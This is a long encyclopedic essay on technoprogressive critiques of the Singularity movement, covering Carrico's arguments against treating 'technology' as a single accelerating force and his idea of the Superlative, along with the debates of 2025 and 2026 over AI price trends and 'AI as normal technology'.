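# Technoprogressive critiques of the Singularity movement

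## The Singularity movement and its technoprogressive critics

The Singularity is an expected turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence arises and transforms human life. The idea took its present form in the 1990s, mostly among American computer scientists, science-fiction writers and internet hobbyists, and by 2000 some of them had begun to organise around it. From about 2001 a small group of left-leaning writers, who came to call themselves technoprogressives, criticised this movement. They too wanted more new technology, and some worked in the same organisations as the people they criticised. They argued that believers in the Singularity treated technological change as one force heading for one immense outcome, and so overlooked the political conflicts over income, climate and war that decide who gains and who loses from a new technology.

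### Three versions of the Singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word "Singularity" its modern sense at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He named four ways it might come about: computers that wake up, large networks that do the same, links between people and machines so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He reasoned that progress would speed up once a greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that such an intelligence could make a still more capable successor in less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought that human models of the world would stop working past that point. He said he would be surprised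 if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He also thought that nobody could stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that any government banning one merely lets a rival get it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He did think people had some freedom over the starting conditions, as someone who sets off an avalanche might have some say in where it begins.

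The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the Singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he predicted it for about 2045 by extending the exponential growth of computing power. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he calculated that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. The summary adds that he seems elsewhere to accept that software must also improve greatly. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reported that he still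 expected human-level AI in 2029 and the merging of brains with AI around 2045.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence treated the Singularity as an engineering project. The self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, at first hoping to hasten the arrival of a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not guarantee good intentions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) therefore described the design features that a benevolent artificial mind would need, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised his account of what such a mind should aim at. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

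People often run these versions together, which Yudkowsky found annoying. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he argued that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. If Kurzweil can forecast the year 2099 by extending today's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, then the future after that point is knowable, which contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view. If smarter minds speed research up to the pace of transistors, as Yudkowsky expected, then progress will stop following Kurzweil's smooth curves. The distinction also matters for the critics, because an argument that refutes Kurzweil's curves may not refute the intelligence explosion.

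### From believing to acting

The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when a writer known as Mark Plus used it for anyone who believed in the Singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to use it for a movement. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, quotes him recalling that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and defined it "to involve activism".

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian in the new sense as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. Thinking the Singularity probable is not enough. He roughly scored commitment at 25 per cent for helping when a chance arises, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which sketched a complete path to the event, he wrote of the future it described,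 "I intend to spend my life making it real."

The definition had two further conditions. A Singularitarian had to regard the Singularity as a natural, non-mystical event triggered by technology, and had to be willing to share humanity's fate, so someone who hoped to upload her own mind first and leave everyone else behind did not qualify. In explaining the second condition, Yudkowsky added, as a personal opinion, that such powerful technology would affect all people alike and that their ideological differences "wouldn't raise a blip". Technoprogressives believed nearly the opposite, that a technology's effects depend on who owns it, who regulates it and who gets access to it, and therefore on ideology and power.

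Kurzweil later used the word more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

Many early Singularitarians came out of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human lifespan, abilities and intelligence beyond present limits. Transhumanists don't necessarily expect a Singularity, and may care far more about ageing than about AI. The movement's politics in its first decade explain much of what followed. The sociologist James Hughes, one of the critics, wrote the main account of those politics.

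*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) traced the movement's most active wing to Max More, a British philosophy student who moved from Oxford to the University of Southern California and in 1988 helped to start a journal called *Extropy*, a name meant as the opposite of entropy. More and his co-founder, T. O. Morrow, set up the Extropy Institute in 1992. Extropians combined great optimism about technology with radical libertarianism. One of their five founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that markets and voluntary cooperation produce a free and dynamic society and that the state hinders it. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who sat on the institute's board, dismissed a question about the social consequences of intelligent robots by saying that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

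In 2000, More softened the principles, replacing spontaneous order with an "open society" under the rule of law. His followers' views changed less. Hughes cites polls of the Extropian mailing list from early 2002 in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists and more than 80 per cent were men. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. The polls covered only people who chose to answer on one email list, so they are weak evidence about transhumanists elsewhere.

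European transhumanists were less libertarian. In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association as a broader home for the movement. Its declaration warned that advanced technology might cause human extinction and called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", though it backed no party or platform. The association's FAQ went further than any Extropian text by suggesting that a society which finds the resulting inequalities unacceptable could raise taxes and provide services, including genetic enhancement, free of charge.

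### What technoprogressives believe

Technoprogressivism holds that technology can emancipate people if they govern it democratically and share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. The rhetorician Dale Carrico gave an early definition in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004), where he called the position "tech-progressivism" and offered it as a better label than "transhumanism". He thought that "transhumanist" and "luddite" sorted people into two tribes that did not exist. He pointed out that someone's view of embryo screening does not reveal their view of automation or artificial intelligence.

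The "if" in the definition is a strict condition. *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), a long post on Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, says that technical advance without a fairer distribution of its results is not progress. It also says that democracy, education and fairness are inadequate for present problems without scientific advance to support them. Carrico therefore wanted a basic income guarantee, partly so that workers could refuse bad terms and partly to offset the concentration of wealth that automation makes easier. He also wanted universal single-payer healthcare, with a grant for people who choose to modify their bodies, and a democratic world federation, because he thought planetary problems needed a planetary government.

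Carrico set this programme against two opponents. Bioconservatives, who may be religious traditionalists or radical ecologists, resist genetic, prosthetic and cognitive modification in the name of what is natural. Pro-market technology enthusiasts also appeal to what is natural, but they mean the market. He thought both ended up defending whoever already held power.

Technoprogressives and transhumanists both want research into longer and healthier lives, and both defend people's right to alter their own bodies and minds. They differ over politics, because only transhumanists can accept leaving distribution to the market. They can also differ over the goal. Carrico wrote, "I neither fear nor hope for the arrival of technologies" that make some people more than human. He wanted such medicine to give people more ways of being human.

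A technoprogressive can also be a transhumanist. Hughes called himself a democratic transhumanist, but Carrico refused the name. *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (Cannon, 2009) reports Carrico's view that transhumanism without its exaggerations is just technoprogressivism, which Carrico described as a commitment to universal healthcare and pro-choice politics. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist himself, agreed that the exaggerations were nonsensical and harmful but denied that transhumanism needed them.

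### The critics

Most of the critics were at some point affiliated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded in 2004 in response to the debate over human enhancement rather than the Singularity. IEET's *Letter from the Executive Director*, written in 2021, says the founders expected titanic struggles over enhancement with conservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, but that the financial crisis, inequality, Covid and the climate took up the intervening years instead. The letter rejects both "whiz-bang feudalism" and "primitive communism". The institute's contributors included both believers in the Singularity and critics of it.

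Dale Carrico was an IEET fellow from 2004 to 2008 and was a doctoral candidate in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, when he became a fellow. Most of his critique appeared on his blog, *Amor Mundi*. He did not oppose technology itself, and in 2005 he described technological development as "the last remaining historical force" with any revolutionary potential. His best-known term, "the Superlative", refers to talk that inflates practical aims into superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. Carrico (2013) later organised his critique around seven distinctions in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*.

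James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and now works at the University of Massachusetts Boston, criticised the Singularity from inside transhumanism. He ran the World Transhumanist Association from 2004 to 2006, and his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) argues that enhancement technologies should be safe, available to everyone and a matter of individual choice. *Technoprogressivism Under Trump* (Hughes, 2016) defines technoprogressivism as the values of the Left Enlightenment applied to the politics of technology. He and Carrico later quarrelled over whether a transhumanist could hold such a position.

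The futurist Jamais Cascio came to the subject from work on long-term thinking. IEET's *Senior Fellows* page describes his interest in openness, transparency and flexibility as ways to make societies more resilient.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, never belonged to the camp. Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, a book on nanotechnology, had his own technical reasons for doubting what transhumanists expected of molecular machines and uploaded minds. By 2015 he was also writing about Carrico's arguments, and Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015) introduced him to Carrico's readers. Jones then announced *Against Transhumanism*, a free 54-page collection, in his blog post *Transhumanism*. Giulio Prisco, a committed transhumanist, nevertheless called *Soft Machines* "highly recommended" in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism'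 by Richard Jones* (2016).

### Chronology, 2001 to 2026

- 2001: The Singularity Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI*. In November Hughes takes his paper on transhumanist politics to the Society for Social Studies of Science.
- 2004: Hughes and Bostrom found the IEET, and Carrico joins as a fellow.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2007: The IEET republishes Carrico's outline of the Superlative, and also a defence of "superlativity" by Prisco. Carrico answers in Amor Mundi's *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense* (2007).
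- 2008: Carrico's fellowship ends.
- 2009: Singularity University, a training programme for business and technology leaders, opens at a NASA research centre in California.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Many of the leading transhumanist organisations sign a Technoprogressive Declaration.
- 2016: Jones publishes *Against Transhumanism*.
- 2021: The IEET, with a large bequest to spend, starts programmes at the University of Massachusetts Boston on AI and work, AI and democracy, and human enhancement.
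- 2024: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closes after 19 years.
- 2025: Adam Becker publishes *More Everything Forever*, an attack on Silicon Valley's plans for the future. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence.
- 2026: Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, reviews Becker's book for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, is himself an IEET fellow.

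Over the same years the movement's themes reached the large AI companies. Kurzweil went to work at Google, where his title is Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, according to the publisher of his latest book. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked through the universities. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits its researchers with being among the first to bring superintelligent AI into academic journals and onto bestseller lists. The institute said in its closing statement that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that had once barely survived at the edge of a single philosophy department. The institute is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and the labs may have found some of those topics without its help.

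## The argument that there is no single thing called technology, and no single progress

Carrico opened his 2013 essay with two distinctions on which the rest of his critique depends. He separated technologies, the particular tools and methods that people use, from "technology", a supposed single thing that advances or threatens. He also separated progress, which people can make only towards an end they have chosen, from "destiny", a course of events that nobody chose or can alter. If he was right, a forecast like Kurzweil's is flawed whatever its dates, because it assigns one speed and one direction to many technologies that move at different speeds and that people want for different reasons.

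### Technologies and "technology"

Carrico wrote as a rhetorician and did not number his premises. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Only particular artifacts and techniques exist, each with its own makers, users and costs.
2. At any moment some of them are improving faster and faster, while others slow down, stall or disappear.
3. Something can accelerate only if it is one thing with one speed.
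4. "Technology" in general is not one thing with one speed.
5. Therefore technology in general cannot accelerate, and still less can its acceleration accelerate.

Carrico never states the third premise, though the conclusion depends on it. He mostly emphasizes how varied technologies are. At any given time people are repairing some, throwing others into landfill, and seeking venture capital for others that do not work yet. He adds that the word "technology" covers a shifting set of things. Clothes, farmland and languages are all human inventions, but they are so familiar that hardly anyone counts them. He quotes Jamais Cascio's joke that technology is "anything invented since you turned 13". If people stop counting inventions as technology once they become familiar, technology will always look new and fast-moving.

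Carrico thought the loose use of the word "technology" did political harm, and he borrowed two ideas to explain how. The first is the geographer David Harvey's idea of a fetishism of technology, in which people credit machines with a power to act that belongs to those who build, buy and use them. Someone who says that automation destroyed a town's jobs, for instance, leaves out the employers who chose to automate. The second is the French critic Roland Barthes's definition of myth as "de-politicized speech", which presents an arrangement that people made, and could make differently, as if it were natural.

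Carrico's main example of such a myth is the quarrel between people who are for technology and people who are against it. Both camps assume that technology is a single thing, so neither asks who pays for a given machine and who profits from it. In his view, this failure to ask usually helps whoever is already in charge.

### Progress and "destiny"

Carrico's argument about progress starts from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who objected to the phrase "Man's conquest of Nature" in *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis held that what people call humanity's power over nature belongs to some people, who may or may not let others benefit from it. Carrico accepted this point but not Lewis's remedy, a moral law supposedly common to all cultures, because he thought that law was too close to the values of a privileged Englishman. Carrico's own argument has five steps.

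1. Progress is always progress towards some end.
2. People hold different ends, and no amount of technical knowledge can settle which ends they ought to hold.
3. So a technical change counts as progress only in relation to an end that somebody holds.
4. Anyone who calls the change neutral, or inevitable, leaves that end out of the discussion.
5. Such talk therefore protects the end from challenge, which is most useful to people whose aims are extreme, unpopular or good only for a minority.

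Carrico's argument does not make all ends equally good. He accepts that people can have good reasons for their ends and can persuade others to share them, and that once they agree on an end, they can discuss how well a technology serves it. He objects to treating progress as an end in itself.

Carrico's example of false neutrality is the word "enhancement". Coaching can raise a pupil's marks in compulsory exams while making the pupil less critical and sociable. Cosmetic surgery can make a face look more like a popular celebrity's and remove what made it distinctive. Carrico says one can plausibly call either an enhancement, but only by ignoring that people disagree about it. He wants anyone who uses the word to say whom the change enhances, for what purpose, and what losses and risks it brings.

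He lists failed promises as examples of false inevitability. Nuclear power was supposed to be too cheap to meter, and computers were supposed to create the paperless office. Automation was supposed to bring leisure and prosperity to everyone, but without strong collective bargaining or progressive taxation, its gains went mostly to people with the highest incomes. He also mentions US senators who wanted to raise the retirement age because futurologists had told them that people were living ever longer. Life expectancy at retirement age had risen much less for working people than the senators supposed.

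The list shows that confident predictions often fail and, in the case of the retirement age, whom the mistake would have hurt. But Carrico chose only failures. Predictions that computers would become cheap and that most people would carry one came true. The last step of his argument, about who usually benefits, is also weaker than the others because he supports it with examples rather than a count. A movement that claims to speak for the majority can also call its success inevitable, as Marxists did with the victory of the working class.

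### From Moore's law to inevitable AI

Carrico combines the two distinctions in describing Moore's law as a "destiny engine." The engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every two years. Others restated this as a law that chip performance doubles at about the same pace. According to Carrico, many futurists conclude from this that AI will inevitably appear, followed soon by human-equivalent AI and soon after that by superhuman AI, whether anyone wants it or not.

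The early steps in the case for a Singularity wrongly treat several technologies as one. Moore's law describes transistor counts, but what a computer can do also depends on its software, and how intelligent it is depends on what one means by intelligence, which Carrico thought AI's champions understood far too narrowly. A doubling of transistors is not evidence that software will improve at the same rate. If the underlying ideas about intelligence were mistaken, he wrote, faster chips would no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand or abacuses would.

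The phrase "whether anyone wants it or not" implies that progress is inevitable. Moore's law held for decades because chipmakers treated the doubling as a target and spent heavily to meet it. Companies, investors and governments then had to decide to use the resulting computing power for AI. Describing AI as the product of a law leaves out these decisions and the question of what the AI is for. A hospital, an army and an advertising company may all want more capable AI, but for very different purposes.

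Developers in the 2020s got much of their models' ability by training them with far more computing power, so the link between computing power and ability that Carrico ridiculed was real. They also needed new methods, enormous collections of text and investors willing to pay, which fits his view that progress never comes from one trend alone. His account is also not quite fair to Kurzweil, who seems to accept that software must improve as well.

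### Can an aggregate accelerate?

Carrico assumes, without saying so, that only a single thing with a single speed can accelerate, which is false. Inflation averages changes in thousands of prices, including those of bread, rent and haircuts, and it can speed up even while some of those prices fall. Likewise, technology as a whole can advance faster even while some technologies stall, if someone can define a suitable average.

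The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar argument about intelligence. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. They argue that size has no single measure, since a snake may be forty feet long and six inches wide, and a large object may be hollow. Yet everyone can confidently say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. AI Futures concludes that intelligence may be hard to compare in close cases but easy in extreme ones. If machines came to outperform people on nearly every measure, pointing out that there are many measures would not help much.

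Carrico's position can survive this objection in a weaker form. People choose the weights in an average, and different weights can give very different rates of progress. An average also only summarizes changes that have other causes, as inflation measures the price increases that bakers and other sellers have made. Someone who says that technology is accelerating may be correct on some measure, but has not yet identified a cause that will sustain the trend.

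Kurzweil thinks his "law of accelerating returns" describes a single technological progress. According to this law, people use each generation of tools to make the next, so capability grows exponentially and the rate of growth itself rises. His best-known evidence is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, which he traces from about 1900 through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He finds that whenever one kind of hardware neared its limits, engineers had another ready to replace it. This answers much of Carrico's argument about stalling, because growth continued through several stalls. But the evidence covers only computation, so Kurzweil needs further arguments about biology and economics to support his predictions of an end to ageing or universal plenty.

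General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are inputs to many industries, so one improvement can speed up work in dozens of places at once. This makes it more reasonable to speak of many fields moving together. Carrico allows that some research programmes "buttress one another", but he treats this as one pattern among several. Language models fit the general-purpose pattern better than most inventions. Doctors, lawyers and programmers often use the same few products, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports a growing role for AI in mathematics papers.

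### A price that falls thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published an estimate in September 2026 that supports Kurzweil's side about as well as any curve could. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, over about three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, so at that rate a score that cost a dollar to reach would cost about 8 cents a year later.

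In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing power and 18 times faster than lithium batteries.

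On this evidence, Carrico was wrong if he meant that nobody can sensibly speak of rapid, sustained and measurable technical change across several tasks. But the figures also show much of the variety he insisted on. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score; two years later the rate was 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the decline reflects business strategy. Their comparison also does not show that newer technologies always improve faster than older ones. Lithium batteries reached the market decades after computers, but their price has fallen more slowly.

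Other researchers have found different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. It also cites earlier work on two mathematics tests, in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one and about 3-fold on the other.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives a much lower number. It builds a price index that adjusts for quality, as statistical agencies do for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies bill, fell by about 40 per cent a year at constant quality. A simpler method that follows each model's own price from month to month showed a fall of only about 7 per cent, because companies seldom cut the price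 of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when several new models went on sale. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

A 40 per cent fall and a thirteenfold fall are compatible because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could finish a set of questions at a given standard, while Zhu averaged list prices across the whole market. Zhu also says that his data cannot test Epoch's figure, but his work shows how much a rate depends on how it is calculated. When he dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the contribution of rising capability to the price fall dropped by about half under two of his three statistical treatments. He could not establish any decline in the price of a completed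 task after adjusting for quality.

The data show that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling very fast. "AI is getting thirteen times cheaper every year" is a looser claim, and "technology is accelerating" goes far beyond the data. A benchmark score is also not the same as useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

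### From price to use

Even an undisputed price curve would not settle how quickly people put AI to use, or who would gain. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built an influential account of AI around these questions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without resembling a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say a core premise of the essay is the rejection of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt. Their framework, which they trace to the theory of how innovations spread, brings them close to Carrico's conclusions on more empirical grounds.

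They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages in turn with language models, AI code editors, individuals making simple apps for themselves, and software tailored to each person. A fall in the price of achieving a given benchmark score directly affects only the early part of this path.

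Factory electrification is the standard example of the delay between adopting a technology and becoming more productive. Beger's *The Installation Trap* reports that electric motors supplied 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and 53 per cent in 1919, yet productivity growth barely changed over those twenty years. In the next decade it rose to 5.3 per cent a year. Most factories had at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old central shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners redesigned their factories around electricity.

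Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in AI. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on a given day. These figures are old for the field, and Stewart reported in October 2026 that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. A month later, the historian Lee Vinsel still told a meeting of fellow historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

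AI Futures replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying systems to predict sepsis, when the boldest users will set the pace. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and in one study that the group cites, 76 per cent of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differed, but a gap that wide suggests nobody had a reliable measure of adoption even within one profession. The forecasters' better argument is that most of their case for AI's importance rests on its use by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research does not have to wait for hospitals to reorganise.

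The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is correct, since gradual early effects are compatible with almost any later outcome. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He adds that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

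A technology's harms can also arrive sooner than its benefits. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but disagreed about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter that they had never relied on slow adoption to argue that misuse was manageable, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a company before doing damage. They rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences. Their reply implies that the same technology can affect employment slowly and computer security quickly, a difference that a single "speed of AI" would hide.

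The belief that technology advances at one unstoppable speed remains common among those who sell AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that many chief executives of AI companies are technological determinists, citing the prediction that a century of progress will fit into the next few years. They think the speed of human and organisational change will hold back the transformation more than any limit on what AI can do. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejected the word "normal" too in her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Carrico's reading of Barthes suggests one reason to be cautious about the word, which can make an arrangement seem natural as easily as "inevitable" can.

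Narayanan and Kapoor partly guard against that by describing their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", one that leaves institutions free to produce very different futures. We cannot use a price index to choose among those futures, or even to find out who is paying for AI now. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies run at large losses, so investors may be covering part of the fall in price. Cheaper AI may also do little for the people it is supposed to serve. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competition in law and scientific research is so fierce that rivals use their productivity gains to outdo one another. For example, both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many documents for the same money without getting any closer to a fair settlement.

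## What Carrico meant by Superlative

Carrico developed the idea of the Superlative to explain why intelligent people found curves like Kurzweil's thrilling, and why they expected immortality and all-knowing machines rather than modest improvements. His argument about the word "technology" explains why he distrusted those curves, but not these reactions.

### Large changes and Superlative ones

In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), Carrico used "Superlative" for talk that treats technology as autonomous, as if it moved under its own power, and that also gives it a "sublime significance", so that people look to it for meaning or deliverance as well as for help with particular problems. Predicting a large change does not by itself make a forecast Superlative, and Carrico accepted that technical change was already sweeping and radical. He thought people who talk in a Superlative way tend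 to borrow religious imagery, believe too readily, and look down on the body and on people who live differently from them.

Carrico described it as a conservative goal for medicine to give everyone on earth the health of today's healthiest people and a lifespan of about a hundred years. He still expected that reaching this goal would change, perhaps beyond recognition, what people regard as normal in pregnancy, illness and death. By his definition, the goal becomes Superlative when someone treats it as the start of an escape from mortality.

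Carrico gave a second account of the term in a series of posts that led up to *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007). He wrote that Superlative talk consists of moral and aesthetic beliefs that people mistake for scientific or political ones. Giulio Prisco had protested that he could believe in Santa Claus and still agree with Carrico about politics. Carrico said he had never denied this and would object only if believers published "serious" policy papers on elf toymaking as the solution to global poverty.

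Nick Tarleton, a Singularitarian who replied beneath *Still More on Superlativity*, saw little in his own movement that fitted the definition. He answered the charge about autonomy by arguing that if a few skilled people with modest resources could build a powerful AI, the wishes of the wider society would matter less than who built it first. Someone can believe that without believing that technology develops by itself. Tarleton also pointed out, correctly, that a technology may be attainable even if some people treat it religiously. Carrico's definition can therefore identify a way of talking, but we need other evidence to decide which forecasts are false.

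### Three divine attributes and their substitutes

In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) organised his critique around the omnipredicates, the traditional attributes of God, and paired each with a technological aim and a practical good.

| Divine attribute | Technological version | Practical good it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge: beliefs that people can justify to one another |
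| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare: treatment that informed people freely choose |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth: wealth that people create together and share |

In Carrico's scheme, the practical good makes each technological aim seem plausible, and the divine attribute makes it exciting. Superlongevity sounds possible because medicine does lengthen lives, and it excites people because they have always wanted to be invulnerable. Carrico thought believers denied relying on either. They called themselves scientific rather than religious, and they treated the slow work of hospitals and legislatures as minor next to the changes they expected. He compared them to a child who cannot imagine an infinite God and so pictures an old man with a long beard in a stone chair.

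Carrico worked out the healthcare row in reply to Anne Corwin, a blogger who loosely called herself a transhumanist. Corwin had observed that treating high blood pressure already extends life, and asked why medicine should not treat other damage that comes with age the same way. Carrico agreed, and thought advocates should therefore stop talking about "defeating aging" and call their work healthcare. He applied this even to SENS, a research programme that aims to repair seven kinds of age-related damage. He reasoned that nearly everyone supports medicine that lengthens life, but this does not mean that nearly everyone secretly hopes for immortality.

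Corwin also questioned the table's pairing of longevity with omnipotence. In the comments on the version of *A Superlative Schema* (2007) on Carrico's own blog, she noted that a truck can still crush a very long-lived person. Carrico answered that he was proposing correlations, not exact parallels. But by 2013 he had changed the row to pair omnipotence with "supercapacitation", a general increase in people's powers that includes enhancement, mind uploading and often near-immortality. He also described the practical goods in more everyday terms, as secure networks and usable software, medical research and access to care, and the administration of public welfare. The blog version now has "reasonableness" instead of warranted knowledge, and "civitas", meaning a culture founded on consent, instead of consensual healthcare.

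The third row is the least convincing, because benevolence is a motive and abundance is a quantity of goods. Carrico connected them through the problem of evil, the question of why anyone suffers if God is good and all-powerful. Believers in superabundance expect machines to produce so much that nobody will need to fight over it. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would have fitted this row better, since its whole purpose is benevolence, but Carrico placed it under omniscience. The table is more useful as a set of suggestive comparisons than as an account of where the ideas came from.

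### From network security to Friendly AI

In 2013 Carrico wrote that believers in superintelligence take over ordinary questions of network security and inflate them into the project of building a Friendly AI. His arguments with Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who supported the Singularity Institute, show how he thought this happened.

Superlative discourse begins with existing problems, such as criminals spreading malicious software, governments using computers for surveillance, and armies automating their weapons. Carrico took these dangers seriously and favoured familiar remedies, such as international conventions on automated weapons and joint policing of malware.

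Then people imagine the danger as a single artificial mind with its own purposes, instead of many programs that companies, criminals and armies write for theirs. This leaves out the makers and users, who are the only ones a court or a treaty could restrain.

People then rank this mind by how smart it is. Two days before *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico published a reply to Anissimov, who had written that enhanced humans or AIs might become substantially smarter than the smartest people. Carrico asked in what respect they would be smarter, and how much intelligence depends on having a body. He thought that equating intelligence with problem-solving left out moral and political judgment, as well as the intelligence of people who cooperate. He wanted to encourage this kind of intelligence with a basic income that would give more people time to take part.

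A series of hypothetical claims then becomes the basis for a moral duty. Anissimov argued that if enhancement did produce a superintelligence, people would be morally obliged to maximise the chance that it cared about humanity as a whole. Carrico replied that the caveats made the scenario almost irrelevant, and that its supporters restored its importance by describing an enormous catastrophe. He invented a Professor Zed, whose deadly "goofog" has a 5 per cent chance of killing a billion people. A billion dollars for an anti-goofog institute then seems cheap, and if donors hesitate, the fundraiser can raise the death toll to two or five billion. Treatable diseases and renewable energy can never compete with invented death tolls.

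The parody depends on the 5 per cent figure being invented. If the figure were well founded, the expected toll would be 50 million deaths, and an institute that could prevent them would pay $20 a life. So Carrico's objection is strong only against probabilities with no evidence behind them, which is the kind he accused Singularitarians of using.

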